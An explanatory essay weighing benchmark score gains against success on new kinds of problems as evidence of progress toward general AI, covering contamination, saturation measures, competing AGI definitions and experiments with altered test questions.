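# Better benchmark scores and new kinds of problems as evidence of progress toward general AI

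## The argument and the terms it uses

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI system with roughly the full range of human cognitive abilities. Researchers disagree about how to tell whether AI is getting closer to it. AI systems improve by scoring higher on tasks that earlier systems could attempt, and by solving new kinds of problems that earlier systems could not handle at all. Some researchers hold that only success on new kinds of problems is good evidence of how near AGI is. Others reply that "new kind" has no clear meaning, or that broad gains on old tests are a good predictor of what a system will be able to do next.

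The question comes up with almost every new model because developers describe their models largely through test scores. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) found 190 different tests in 61 reports that large developers issued between January 2022 and November 2025.

### Benchmarks and what moves a score

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare systems. A typical benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, contains 500 real software issues (mostly bug reports and requests) from 12 open-source Python projects, according to the *SWE-bench Verified* page by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. A model reads the issue and the code and writes a fix, and automated tests check whether the fix works. The score is the share of issues fixed.

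A score like this doesn't directly measure what people want to know. *Measuring the Progress of AI Research*, an Electronic Frontier Foundation pilot project by Eckersley and Nasser, distinguishes between problems, metrics and measurements. Image classification is a problem, the ImageNet contest supplies a metric for it, and each entry's result is a measurement. The best error rate on ImageNet fell from 0.28 in 2010 to 0.023 in 2017, which shows improvement on the metric. Concluding that computers can recognize what is in a picture requires a further inference, and concluding that they are becoming generally intelligent requires a much larger one.

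Developers can raise a score by training a larger model with more data and computing power, which tends to help on many tasks at once. They can also train on material that resembles the test. Without changing the model, they can improve its harness, the software that feeds it information, stores its notes and carries out its actions. Epoch AI warns that it significantly upgraded its SWE-bench harness in February 2026, so a jump in its results around that date may be partly due to the harness.

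Training on material that resembles the test need not involve cheating. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) uses "training on the test task" for any practice that draws on knowledge of the evaluation tasks during training, and distinguishes it from training on the test questions themselves. One of its cases is MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that covers dozens of academic and professional subjects. Newer models scored higher on MMLU than older models trained with the same amount of computing power, so they seemed to use that power better. After Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues adjusted for training on the test task, old and new models had the same accuracy for a given amount of computing power. Accuracy still rose with computing power, so the finding removes the newer models' apparent advantage but not the gains from scale.

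Contamination is the presence of test questions, or very similar material, in a model's training data. A model that has seen an answer may recall it, when the test's designers wanted the model to work it out. OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified in August 2024 and abandoned it eighteen months later. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) cites growing contamination and recommends a successor, SWE-bench Pro.

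Saturation is the point at which top scores are so high that a benchmark no longer separates systems. Akhtar and colleagues turned the idea into a number. Take the five best scores on a test of n questions, written as fractions from s1 (best) down to s5. The expected noise in the gap between best and fifth best is

SE = √[ s1(1 − s1)/√n + s5(1 − s5)/√n ]

and the saturation index is

S = exp(−R²), where R = (s1 − s5)/SE.

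Akhtar and colleagues divide by √n, rather than by n as in the textbook formula for sampling error, so that a few very large benchmarks do not dominate the comparison. An index near 1 means that the top systems' scores are within noise of one another. On a 400-question test where the best system gets 92% and the fifth-best gets 90%, the index is about 0.95. If the fifth-best gets only 70%, the index drops to about 0.03.

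Of the 60 text benchmarks in the study, 29 had an index of 0.7 or more, and 14 of those reached 0.9. Older benchmarks tended to have a higher index. Keeping the test questions private, the usual defence against contamination, made no visible difference, but only four benchmarks did this, too few to draw a conclusion. The index measures the gap between systems, not how high they score, so a benchmark on which five systems all scored about 30% would also count as saturated. Akhtar and colleagues call that case stagnation and concede that it is often hard to distinguish from true saturation.

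A benchmark may be saturated simply because systems have mastered the task. GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, remained unsaturated for years, but Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) now counts it as saturated, along with many other tests in science, mathematics and coding. These tests all used only text, were easy to grade and took a human expert at most several hours. So even if systems have truly mastered every one of them, they have mastered a fairly particular sort of task.

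### Two working definitions of AGI

How strongly a higher benchmark score supports a claim of progress toward AGI depends on how AGI is defined. One working definition is based on the range of tasks a system can do. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) require an AGI to match or exceed "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". They use human psychological tests, adapted for AI systems, to measure ten equally weighted broad abilities from a standard theory of human intelligence. OpenAI's GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27%, and its GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%.

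Only one of the ten abilities, on-the-spot reasoning, is directly about unfamiliar problems. It accounts for 7 of the 30 points that separate the two models. Mathematics accounts for another 6, and hearing and vision together for 10. By this definition all 30 points are progress toward AGI, whether the model gained them through practice or through something more flexible. Both models scored zero on long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning new things and retain them. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system could reach 90% overall while still scoring zero on this ability, and be badly impaired, so they advise reporting the score for each ability along with the total. They also say that passing a particular dataset is usually necessary for having an ability but not enough to prove it.

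*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) sorts AGI definitions into families and tests claims of AGI against them. It finds that this definition has a precise comparison group, the well-educated adult. But the definition leaves open whether it is enough for a system to perform when a person prompts it.

The other working definition is based on how efficiently a system learns new tasks. François Chollet, who designed the ARC puzzles, defined intelligence along these lines in 2019. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) favours such definitions because they include a measure, how quickly a system adapts to new tasks. The paper objects to definitions based on the range of tasks a system can do. It argues that a system with finite resources cannot be directly good at everything, and that human cognition is not all that general either.

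A system can be close to AGI by one definition and far from it by the other. Suppose a company trains a system separately on ten thousand office tasks until it does each as well as a trained person. By the definition based on range, it is close to AGI. But if it then needs another year of training for task 10,001, it has made little progress by the definition based on learning. The opposite would be true of a system that learns very quickly but knows almost nothing yet.

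### The argument in premises

An established task, in what follows, is a type of task that developers have already built systems for, trained them on or measured them against. A new kind of problem is a type that earlier systems could not handle and for which nobody specifically prepared the system in question. Generalization is performing well on cases that differ from those in training. With these terms the argument runs:

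1. A score on an established task can rise through data, practice or engineering aimed at that task.
2. Gains of this sort need not carry over to other tasks.
3. Generality is the ability to handle what one was not prepared for.
4. So success on a new kind of problem is better evidence of progress toward AGI than a higher score on an established task.

Premise 1 is hard to dispute after the MMLU and SWE-bench cases. Premise 2 is true but weak, because gains that are not guaranteed to carry over may still do so most of the time. The conclusion holds only if gains fail to carry over fairly often, and whether they do is an empirical question.

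Premise 3 follows almost directly if AGI is defined by learning. Someone who defines AGI by range can reject it, since a system that developers have prepared for every human task would count as AGI. The usual answer is that work keeps producing tasks nobody listed in advance, so a system can't cover the full range without some ability to handle unlisted tasks. That seems right for an open-ended range such as "most jobs", but it is less compelling for a closed list of ten abilities.

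The conclusion is only a comparison. It does not make benchmark scores worthless, and someone can accept it while reading scores with interest.

### Where the argument comes from

In May 1997 IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov. A month later John McCarthy (1997), one of the founders of AI research, complained in *AI as Sport*, a book review in *Science*, about how programmers had achieved this. Researchers had long compared chess to Drosophila, the fruit fly that geneticists study because it is convenient. McCarthy wrote that computer chess had developed as if geneticists had spent their time since 1910 breeding flies to race. There would be some science, he wrote, "but mainly we would have very fast fruit flies".

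McCarthy complained that chess programmers had improved their programs' scores by abandoning or neglecting three mechanisms that he thought harder problems would require. Early programs picked out a few promising moves and ignored the rest. Programmers dropped this around 1969, because a chess position allows only about 40 moves and a fast computer can look at all of them. Play improved, since the early programs had sometimes thrown out good moves. Programmers also dropped a mechanism from an early Soviet program, which could reject a move because a similar one had failed in a parallel position. The third mechanism, which no chess program had, was the human habit of splitting a position into regions and thinking about each somewhat separately. The review in effect proposes testing programs on a board 8 squares by 32. McCarthy expected people to play almost as well on it as on the normal board,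 while the programs of the day could not search deeply on it.

McCarthy also wrote that splitting up the position was absolutely necessary for the board game Go. In January 2016 Google DeepMind announced that its program AlphaGo had beaten the European Go champion, Fan Hui, by five games to none. AlphaGo concentrated on promising moves, as McCarthy thought any Go program must, but it had no built-in method for splitting up positions. It combined neural networks with a search through possible moves, and its largest version ran on 1,920 ordinary processors and 280 graphics processors. AlphaGo could only play Go, yet it succeeded at a problem that was supposed to require a more human way of thinking.

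By then the term AGI was in use. In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*, Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, traces its popularity to researchers who felt that projects such as Deep Blue had narrowed the field. Joanna Bryson, who was working in AI at the time, remembers people using the term to disparage everyone else's work, and points out that many of the "narrow" projects later helped the field advance.

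Forecasts for 2017 illustrate the difference between the two kinds of progress. In *Review of my 2017 Forecasts*, Brundage (2018) reviewed predictions from a year earlier. Brundage had given an 80% chance that the best median score across about fifty Atari video games would be between 300% and 500% at the end of the year, on a scale where 0 is random play and 100 is a professional game tester. The best system reached 434%, using far more computing power than earlier ones. Brundage had also given a 70% chance of impressive transfer learning, in which a system uses what it learned on one task to do well on another, but scored that prediction false on expert advice and admitted that the wording had been too vague. Even the Atari result came from one design trained from scratch separately for each game, so no single trained system could play them all.

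Brundage drew the distinction in a February 2016 blog post about AlphaGo, writing that progress so far had produced "general approaches for building narrow systems" and that this did not entail much progress toward general approaches for building general systems. A 2017 survey of trends in chess, Go, vision, speech and language repeated the remark. It showed a sudden jump in image and speech recognition with deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers, while chess ratings had risen in a fairly straight line without it. The survey found no estimates of trends in cross-domain generalization, meaning how well systems do outside the field they learned in.

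The argument has since become common outside research papers. In an Effective Altruism Forum discussion, *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark*, one participant saw no way to quantify intelligence and judged how far off AGI was by the problems that people find easy but leading models still could not solve.

### Why one result can count for more than another

Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, makes the comparison in the conclusion more exact. Let G stand for "this system is general" and E for "it succeeded on this test". Then

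P(G given E) = P(E given G) × P(G) / [ P(E given G) × P(G) + P(E given not G) × P(not G) ].

Suppose someone thinks there is a 20% chance that a system is general, and that a general system would pass a given test with probability 0.9. If the test is an established task, a system that is not general would pass with probability 0.6, because its developers had plenty of chance to prepare it. A pass then raises the 20% to 0.18/(0.18 + 0.48), or about 27%. If the test instead poses a new kind of problem, which a system that is not general would solve with probability 0.1, a pass raises the 20% to 0.18/(0.18 + 0.08), or about 69%.

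These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones. Both sides can agree that a general system would probably pass. They disagree about the chance that a system without generality would also pass. Contamination, practice on similar material and a purpose-built harness all raise that chance, and they can do so even for a problem that looks new.

On the established task, a pass multiplies the odds of generality by 1.5, while a failure divides them by 4 and lowers the belief from 20% to about 6%. Failing an old benchmark may therefore be stronger evidence against generality than passing it is evidence for generality. Four independent passes, each multiplying the odds by 1.5, would raise the belief from 20% to about 56%. But if the same sort of preparation produced all four passes, they are not independent, and together they may be only slightly stronger evidence than one.

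Critics raise four objections to the argument. First, nobody can count kinds of problems. Scientific American notes a similar gap in a well-known Google DeepMind scheme for grading AGI, which does not specify how many tasks separate a general system from a narrow one. Second, a new kind of problem becomes an established task once its test is public and developers can practise for it. Third, a narrow system can solve a new kind of problem, as AlphaGo did, so the probability of 0.1 may be far too low. Fourth, old scores may predict new successes if one underlying ability drives results across many tasks, or if the distortions in single benchmarks mostly cancel out in a large enough collection, a possibility that *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* cautiously considers.

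## Definitions of a new kind of problem

A problem can be new relative to a system's training data, to what its developers foresaw, to what earlier systems could do, or to what humans have already solved.

A problem can be new by one of these comparisons and not by another. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) presents a set of small video games for testing AI systems, which Chollet, a co-founder of the foundation, helped to design. The player sees a 64 by 64 grid of coloured cells, gets no instructions, and has to work out the rules and how to win by trying moves. The foundation keeps some games private, so they are absent from the training data and new by that comparison. They are only partly new to developers, who have never seen them but know the format, controls and design principles. Compared with earlier systems, they were new in March 2026, when leading systems scored below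 1%. They are not new to humans, since people solved every game in the foundation's trials. An unsolved conjecture in mathematics can be new to humans, because no one has proved it, but not to developers, who may have trained a system on thousands of other proofs.

A new kind of problem, as defined earlier, has to be new compared with both what earlier systems could do and what the developers prepared for. Outsiders can look up what earlier systems could do, but they rarely see the training data, so it is much harder for them to find out what the developers prepared for. Preparation matters because it distinguishes a flexible system from one built for the job. Deep Blue, for example, did something no earlier computer had done, but its developers had built it specifically for that task.

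### Skill and the ability to acquire it

*On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) contains the most detailed attempt to define novelty relative to preparation. It defines skill as how well a system performs a task, and intelligence as how efficiently the system acquires new skills. In people the two go together. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a strong player must have learned it, probably using abilities that also help with learning other things.

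The same inference fails for machines, because developers can produce skill by writing their own knowledge into the program or by supplying unlimited training data. Chollet's example is a lookup table that stores a good move for each of a vast number of situations in a video game. When a new situation comes up, the program uses the move stored for the most similar one. With enough data, such a table could play any video game well, but it would hardly generalize. A real case is OpenAI Five, a system that beat top players of the video game Dota 2 after the equivalent of 45,000 years of play. When OpenAI let the public play against it, people who were not champions found ways within days to beat it reliably.

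Defenders of AI have long complained that critics stop counting an ability as intelligence once a machine has it. Chollet replies that this complaint confuses the process of intelligence with its product, since the intelligence that went into building a chess program was the programmers'. This seems right for Deep Blue but less clearly right for a system that learns. Chollet grants that such a system may be intelligent, though learning from data does not guarantee it.

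Chollet distinguishes system-centric generalization, the ability to handle situations the system has not met, from developer-aware generalization, the ability to handle situations that neither the system nor its developers have met. Suppose an engineer works out the trick to a type of IQ puzzle and writes a program that applies it. The program can solve puzzles it has never processed, but it shows no developer-aware generalization, because the engineer had already solved that type of puzzle.

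Chollet also ranks generalization by how far new cases lie from familiar ones:

| Level | What the system can handle | Chollet's example |
|---|---|---|
| None | Cases that involve no uncertainty | A tic-tac-toe program that works through every position |
| Local | New cases of a familiar sort | A program that tells cats from dogs in new photos |
| Broad | Unforeseen situations across a category of related tasks | A robot that can make coffee in a random kitchen |
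| Extreme | Entirely new tasks with only abstract similarities to earlier ones | Humans |

Chollet wrote in 2019 that even the most advanced AI systems had arguably not reached the broad level. Adding more tasks to a benchmark does not by itself test for that level, because developers who know the tasks in advance can prepare for each one.

### The formula

Chollet's formula relies on algorithmic complexity. The algorithmic complexity of a piece of data s, written H(s), is the length of the shortest program that outputs s. H(s | r) is the length of the shortest program that outputs s given r as input. If r contains most of the information needed to produce s, then H(s | r) is small.

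Let Sol be the shortest program that performs a task at or above a chosen level of skill. Chollet defines three quantities, each as a fraction of the length of Sol:

Priors: P = [ H(Sol) − H(Sol | initial system) ] / H(Sol)

Experience: E = Σ [ H(Sol | system at step t) − H(Sol | system at step t, data at step t) ] / H(Sol)

Generalization difficulty: GD = H(Sol | training solution, initial system) / H(Sol)

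Priors are the part of the solution that the system contains before training starts. Experience is the total amount of relevant information that was new to the system at each training step. Repeated information does not add to a fast learner's experience, because the learner has already absorbed it.

Generalization difficulty measures how much of the solution is still missing given both the initial system and the "training solution", the shortest program that performs perfectly on the training cases. It is high when the simplest rule that worked in training needs a lot of rewriting to work in the test. Chollet illustrates this with points on a line. In training, a program learns that −0.75 is "false" and 0.15 is "true". One of the shortest rules that fit is "true if above zero", but it fails in the test, where −0.1 is "true". A longer program that stores both training points and copies the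 label of the nearer one gets it right.

The intelligence of a system over a set of tasks is then

I = average over tasks T of { ω × θ × Σ [ p(C) × GD / (P + E) ] }

Here θ is the level of skill that counts as solving the task, and ω is the value the evaluator places on solving it. C is a curriculum, meaning one possible course of training, and p(C) is its probability. The sum includes only curricula that bring the system to the required skill, so a system that often fails to learn scores lower. The scope is the set of tasks, which for human-like intelligence would be tasks that matter to people.

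This makes novelty a matter of degree and dependent on the system. The same problem can have a generalization difficulty of 0.8 for one system and 0.05 for a better-prepared one.

### Equal scores and unequal preparation

Suppose systems A and B both solve 80% of a set of puzzles. A's built-in knowledge supplies 10% of the solution and its training another 30%, and its generalization difficulty is 0.6. B's built-in knowledge supplies 50% and its training 40%, and its generalization difficulty is 0.1. If ω and θ are 1 and training always succeeds, A gets 0.6/(0.1 + 0.3) = 1.5, while B gets 0.1/(0.5 + 0.4), or about 0.11. A and B would tie on a benchmark, but by Chollet's measure A is more than 13 times as intelligent. Someone choosing a system for unfamiliar work should prefer A, though the difference doesn't matter to someone who only wants these puzzles solved.

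Nobody can do this calculation for a real system. No program can compute algorithmic complexity in general, and Chollet concedes that fully quantifying a system's prior knowledge would usually be impractical. The practical advice is to compare systems with similar priors on the same tasks and see which needs less experience to reach a fixed level of skill. Even that is hard with today's language models, which are trained on much of the internet. Whether that material counts as priors or as experience makes little difference to the denominator, since the formula adds the two, but an outsider cannot measure the total.

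More strangely, the formula lowers a system's score for what it already knows. If a system starts out able to do a job, that job poses almost no generalization difficulty and so adds almost nothing to the system's measured intelligence. Chollet intends this, but it means a system could become able to do nearly all human work while its measured intelligence stayed low. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), written as a dialogue, doubts that the everyday notion of intelligence comes down to efficiency in acquiring skills, though it accepts that such efficiency is one manifestation of intelligence. Chollet claims only that his definition is useful, not that it is the one true definition.

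### A measure without novelty

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, had already proposed a formula that gives novelty no special place. They start from the idea that intelligence is the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and take the range as wide as they can:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

The sum runs over every environment μ that a computer could simulate and whose total reward is at most 1. V(π, μ) is agent π's expected total reward in that environment. K(μ) is the environment's algorithmic complexity, the same idea as Chollet's H. Each extra bit of complexity halves the weight, so an environment that takes ten more bits to describe counts for about a thousandth as much.

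Deep Blue scores very badly by this measure because it gets a high reward in one fairly complex environment, chess, and little anywhere else. Legg and Hutter describe a crude agent that keeps a table of which actions led to reward after which observations. It picks the best-looking action 90% of the time and acts at random otherwise. This agent would rank above Deep Blue because it can exploit some regularity in almost every environment.

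How an agent obtains its reward doesn't affect the result. A and B would get equal credit on the puzzles they both solve, and A could score higher only by earning more reward in other environments. In practice it probably would, because nobody can prepare an agent separately for infinitely many environments, so a very high total requires an agent that adapts. With a range this wide, breadth and the ability to handle unfamiliar problems nearly coincide, but they diverge when the range shrinks to a list that developers can work through.

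Chollet objects to a universal range of tasks because human intelligence is itself specialized. People are very good at finding a short route through a few points on a map, but when asked for the longest route, they do worse than a very simple rule of thumb, which is to keep going to the farthest point. Legg and Hutter themselves wonder whether humans would score very high compared with some learning algorithms. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), which Legg and Hutter co-wrote, allows that one could restrict the tasks to those of current and future human interest, but warns that a strict restriction would invalidate many of the theory's guarantees.

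The weights are also disputed. Legg and Hutter justify them by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the wide range of environments but rejects this justification. Legg and Hutter's formula, like Chollet's, also does not translate directly into a test. Legg and Veness (2011) note in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* that it is computable only in the limit, which makes a practical test hard to build.

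### A test based on program length

The ARC Prize Foundation defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, which is close to what Chollet's theory would suggest. To test for it, the foundation needed games that differed from one another. As a practical check, its staff treated two games as probably too similar if a single program could solve both and was at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined.

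Suppose each of two games takes a 400-line program to solve. The games count as too alike if a single program of at most 400 lines solves both. Suppose also that 300 of the 400 lines handle mechanics that the games share, and each game needs 100 lines of its own. A program that solves both then takes 500 lines. That is 37.5% shorter than the 800 lines of two separate programs but still over the 400-line limit, so the games count as distinct even though three quarters of each solution is the same.

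The threshold is more lenient than it looks. A program that solves both games also solves each one alone, so it can't be shorter than the shortest solution to whichever game needs more code. That solution makes up at least half of the combined length. If all the programs were as short as possible, a pair of games could fail only when one program, no longer than either separate solution, solved both. Real programs are longer than necessary, so real pairs can fail more easily, but the result then depends partly on how concisely someone wrote the code.

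Chollet's 2019 paper defines a finer-grained version of the same idea. The generalization difficulty from one task to another is the share of the second task's solution that is still missing when the first task's solution is known. In the 400-line example, it is about 25%. This number measures how far apart two games are, whereas the foundation's check gives only a yes or no.

The check can catch near-duplicates within a collection, but its result depends on people's choice of the 50% threshold, the programming language and the library of ready-made functions. The designers also wanted the games to be unlike existing video games, and had to rely more on judgment for that. A difference between two games also doesn't show that either is new to a particular AI system. Each puzzle in the foundation's earlier tests was reasonably unique, but the foundation believes that leading models had trained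 on so many similar puzzles that they needed little adaptation to solve them. It concludes that private test material must differ in kind from anything public.

### Definitions based on breadth

Other researchers measure breadth and give novelty little or no weight. Hendrycks and colleagues list ten abilities, including on-the-spot reasoning, which they test partly with a task where the test-taker infers an unstated sorting rule from feedback on guesses. Chollet had argued against such lists in 2019. He wrote that AI tests should draw inspiration from human ability categories without following them strictly, and that a test of generality should leave out abilities that come from experience, such as reading and writing. General knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics account for 29 of GPT-5's 57 points on the ten-ability list.

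Still, a fixed list can expose weaknesses that a set of unfamiliar puzzles would miss. Hendrycks and colleagues say developers use a model's strengths to cover for its weaknesses. A model that cannot store new memories can keep a long record of recent text, such as an entire codebase, in its context window. This works for a while, but they argue that it fails on tasks that require days or weeks of accumulated context. A test made of twenty-minute games might never reveal this weakness.

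An average can hide it too. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* reads the definition as requiring parity across the whole profile, so GPT-5 would fail whatever its total. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, builds the same concern into the score by replacing the ordinary average with a family of averages:

M(p) = [ (s1^p + s2^p + … + sn^p) / n ]^(1/p)

The s values are the scores on n abilities. At p = 1, M(p) is the ordinary average. As p falls, low scores pull the result down more. For a system that scores 90 on one ability and 10 on another, the ordinary average is 50, the geometric average (the limit as p approaches 0) is 30, and the harmonic average (p = −1) is 18. Fourati's measure is the mean of M(p) over all values of p from −1 to 1.

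GPT-4 falls from 27% to 7% on this measure, and GPT-5 falls from 58% (Fourati's slightly higher figure for its ordinary average) to 24%. Both look much further from AGI, but GPT-5's score is now more than three times GPT-4's, instead of about twice. The exact figures depend on how zeros are handled. A single zero would make the geometric average zero, so Fourati replaces zeros with one millionth. Using one thousandth would double GPT-5's geometric average from 16% to about 32%. An even profile is also no evidence of flexibility, since developers could produce one by training for each weak ability in turn.

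*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) sets out Google DeepMind's version, which also has ten entries. Eight are basic faculties, such as attention, memory and learning, and the other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine them. Testers would give the same tasks to AI systems and to a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. Each system would then get a profile showing what percentage of people it outperforms on each faculty. The tasks should be held out, meaning that their questions stay private, so the questions are new to the system, although developers may already know the kinds of task. Burnell and colleagues call the list a starting point and think some aspects of human cognition will probably turn out not to matter for machines. They also report large gaps in the available tests for learning, attention,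 social cognition and metacognition (knowledge and control of one's own thinking).

In *On the Measure of a Model*, Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) propose dropping the concept of intelligence and measuring generality instead, meaning a system's expected performance across a distribution of tasks. They argue that scores on "intelligence" benchmarks such as ARC poorly predict which models people prefer or which do well on practical tasks.

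The paper illustrates the proposal with three engineers who build robots for handball, badminton and polo. One assumes that only handball and badminton matter, and the robot fails at polo. Another searches for a hidden "athletic intelligence" and finds no single quantity that fits all three sports. The third optimizes for the whole range of sports and succeeds, but had included polo from the start. The example therefore supports preparing for a wide range of tasks, but gives little evidence about how to prepare for a sport that nobody had thought of. A mathematical result in the paper has the same limit. Averaging over n independent tasks reduces the error in estimating general performance by a factor of about √n if the tasks come from the distribution one cares about, but a new kind of problem may well lie outside that distribution.

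### Whether kinds can be counted

One objection is that nobody can count kinds of problems, since the count depends on how broadly a kind is defined. AlphaGo solved a new kind of problem if Go is its own kind, but it only did better at an established kind if the kind is "two-player board games". The choice of definition can also reverse a comparison between systems. Suppose system X is the first to master three particular board games, and system Y is the first to repair engines and to interpret X-rays. If each game counts as a separate kind, X has solved three new kinds and Y has solved two. If board games count as one kind, Y leads by two to one.

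The two lists of ten show that experts classify abilities differently even when they start from the same science. Hendrycks and colleagues count speed as an ability and have no separate entries for attention or metacognition, whereas Burnell and colleagues list both and treat speed as a separate measure of performance.

How abilities are sorted affects some averages much more than others. Hendrycks and colleagues split long-term memory into storage, where GPT-5 scores zero, and retrieval, where it gets 4 points out of 10. Merging the two into one ability and weighting the resulting nine abilities equally would raise GPT-5's ordinary average only from 57% to about 61%, and GPT-4's from 27% to about 28%. But the merger would also remove the zero from GPT-5's profile, which would raise its geometric average from 16% to above 50%. Fourati says that the method makes no assumptions about how abilities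 are sorted. The formula does accept any list of abilities, but the results can depend heavily on the list.

The difficulty remains when the definition is mathematical. Algorithmic complexity depends on the "reference machine", in effect the programming language used to measure program length. Legg and Hutter admit that changing the reference machine can change which of two agents ranks higher. They expect the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents and simple reference machines, but found no elegant solution.

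Dhar and colleagues suggest arranging tasks by difficulty, which makes the labels irrelevant, then recording a system's average success at each level and measuring how tightly its successes cluster. Their measure of generality is 1 divided by the spread. This measure is misleading on its own, because a system that solves everything up to difficulty 1 and nothing beyond gets about 3.5, while one that solves everything up to difficulty 10 gets about 0.11. Evaluators therefore also have to check how far up the scale the successes reach. They need an agreed scale of difficulty as well, and the ARC-AGI-3 games, which are easy for people and very hard for the AI systems of early 2026, show that what is difficult for machines can differ from what is difficult for humans.

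A better reply to the objection is that the argument for new problems depends on how likely it is that preparation alone explains a system's success, not on a count of kinds of problems. Chollet's generalization difficulty addresses that likelihood directly, since it compares the solution with what the system and its developers started from. For a Go program, one asks how much of the solution its developers supplied and how much of it would carry over to another game, without having to decide whether Go and chess are one kind of problem or two.

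The objection defeats claims such as "this model solved five new kinds of problem", unless the person making the claim fixed the list of kinds before seeing the results. It is much weaker against the claim that a system solved a particular problem without training on anything close to it. Deciding what counts as close still takes judgment, as the program-length test shows, but people who sort problems differently can often agree that a problem is far from anything in the training data. The greater obstacle is practical. Judging the distance requires knowing what the training data contained, and usually only the developers know that.

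## Experiments with altered and freshly written test questions

Outsiders who can't see the training data can still change the test. They take a benchmark on which models do well, write questions that differ from it in a known way, and measure how far the scores fall. They may write new questions of the same type, change the names, numbers or incidental details in existing ones, or keep a familiar task but change a rule it depends on.

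One question in school arithmetic, adapted from Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues' *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), shows how the alterations work:

| Version | Question | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Starting question | Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday. How many does he have? | 44 + 58 + 88 = 190 |
| New names | The same, but Mia picks plums | 190 |
| New numbers | 31 on Friday, 46 on Saturday, twice Friday's number on Sunday | 31 + 46 + 62 = 139 |
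| Irrelevant detail | The starting question, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average | 190 |
| Changed rule | The starting question, with every number written in base 9 | 212 in base 9 (173 in ordinary numbers) |

In base 9 the digits run from 0 to 8 and "10" means nine, so "44" means 4 × 9 + 4, or 40.

A model that has only memorized the answer 190 will get the new numbers wrong. A model trained on thousands of similar questions should handle new numbers but may make mistakes in base 9, where carrying at ten gives the wrong answer. A model that has learned addition in general should get every version right.

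### New questions of the same type

The best-known early experiment, *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019), rebuilt the ImageNet image-recognition test with 10,000 new pictures. The pictures came from the same photo-sharing site as the originals and from about the same years, and paid workers checked the labels under the original instructions. Models scored roughly 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new test than on the original, and the best model dropped from 83% to 72%.

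The models nevertheless kept almost the same order. Their scores fitted a simple line:

new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2 points

A model with 80% on the old test would get about 69% on the new one, and a model with 70% would get about 57%, so the better model's lead grows slightly. If later models had gained mainly by adapting to the particular pictures in the old test, their lead should have shrunk. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new pictures were slightly harder. When they kept only the easiest pictures from their pool, the models scored almost as high as they had on the old test. A lower score on a rebuilt test therefore doesn't prove that anyone overfitted the old one, and in this case the progress on the old test was real.

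Memorization is a bigger worry with language models, because developers train them on text from all over the internet. GSM8K, a set of about 8,500 school arithmetic problems, has been online since OpenAI released it in 2021. For *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024), Zhang, Da and colleagues tested models on a replacement set of 1,205 new problems, which they hired people to write without help from language models. In one, Lee buys 6 shares at $40 each and wants to make a $24 profit, so he has to sell them at $44 each.

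The researchers also tried to rule out the explanation found with ImageNet, that the new questions were harder. They matched the new problems to the old ones by number of steps and size of answer. People asked to pick the one new problem out of a group of five were right 22% of the time, when guessing would give 20%. In fifteen minutes, people solved an average of 4.4 new problems or 4.1 old ones, so the new set was, if anything, slightly easier.

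Scores fell by as much as 8 points on the new problems. Almost every Phi and Mistral model did worse, whatever its size, while the leading models of the time, from the GPT, Claude and Gemini families, lost little or nothing. Models that gave a higher probability to the exact text of GSM8K tended to lose more, which suggests that they had partly memorized it. But even the inflated scores mostly reflected real ability. Phi-2, a small model, lost 6 points and still solved more than half of the new problems.

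Leading models may have done well because their developers kept the test out of the training data, or because strong models learn the skill even when they have seen the answers. Zhang and colleagues lean towards the second explanation because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without signs of overfitting, and it seems unlikely that the company kept the test out of the training data for its largest model alone.

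*GIM* (2026), a benchmark whose tasks each combine several cognitive skills, offers similar evidence from its public and private questions. Across 47 model configurations, ability estimated from the public questions correlated at about 0.97 with ability estimated from the private ones, and no model did noticeably better on the public questions. This is reassuring about *GIM* but less so about older benchmarks, whose questions have had years to spread.

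### New names, numbers and details

Mirzadeh and colleagues, most of them at Apple, turned 100 GSM8K questions into templates and generated 50 versions of each, with new names and numbers. They ran 25 models on the resulting 5,000 questions. Changing only the names made little difference to average scores, and changing the numbers made more. They also added further conditions to the questions or, in a separate test, a detail that sounds relevant but isn't. Four of the models scored as follows, in per cent:

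| Model | Original questions | New names and numbers | Two extra conditions | An irrelevant detail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0 | 80.7 | 37.5 | 18.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 87.0 | 79.1 | 41.8 | 22.3 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 94.0 | 77.4 |

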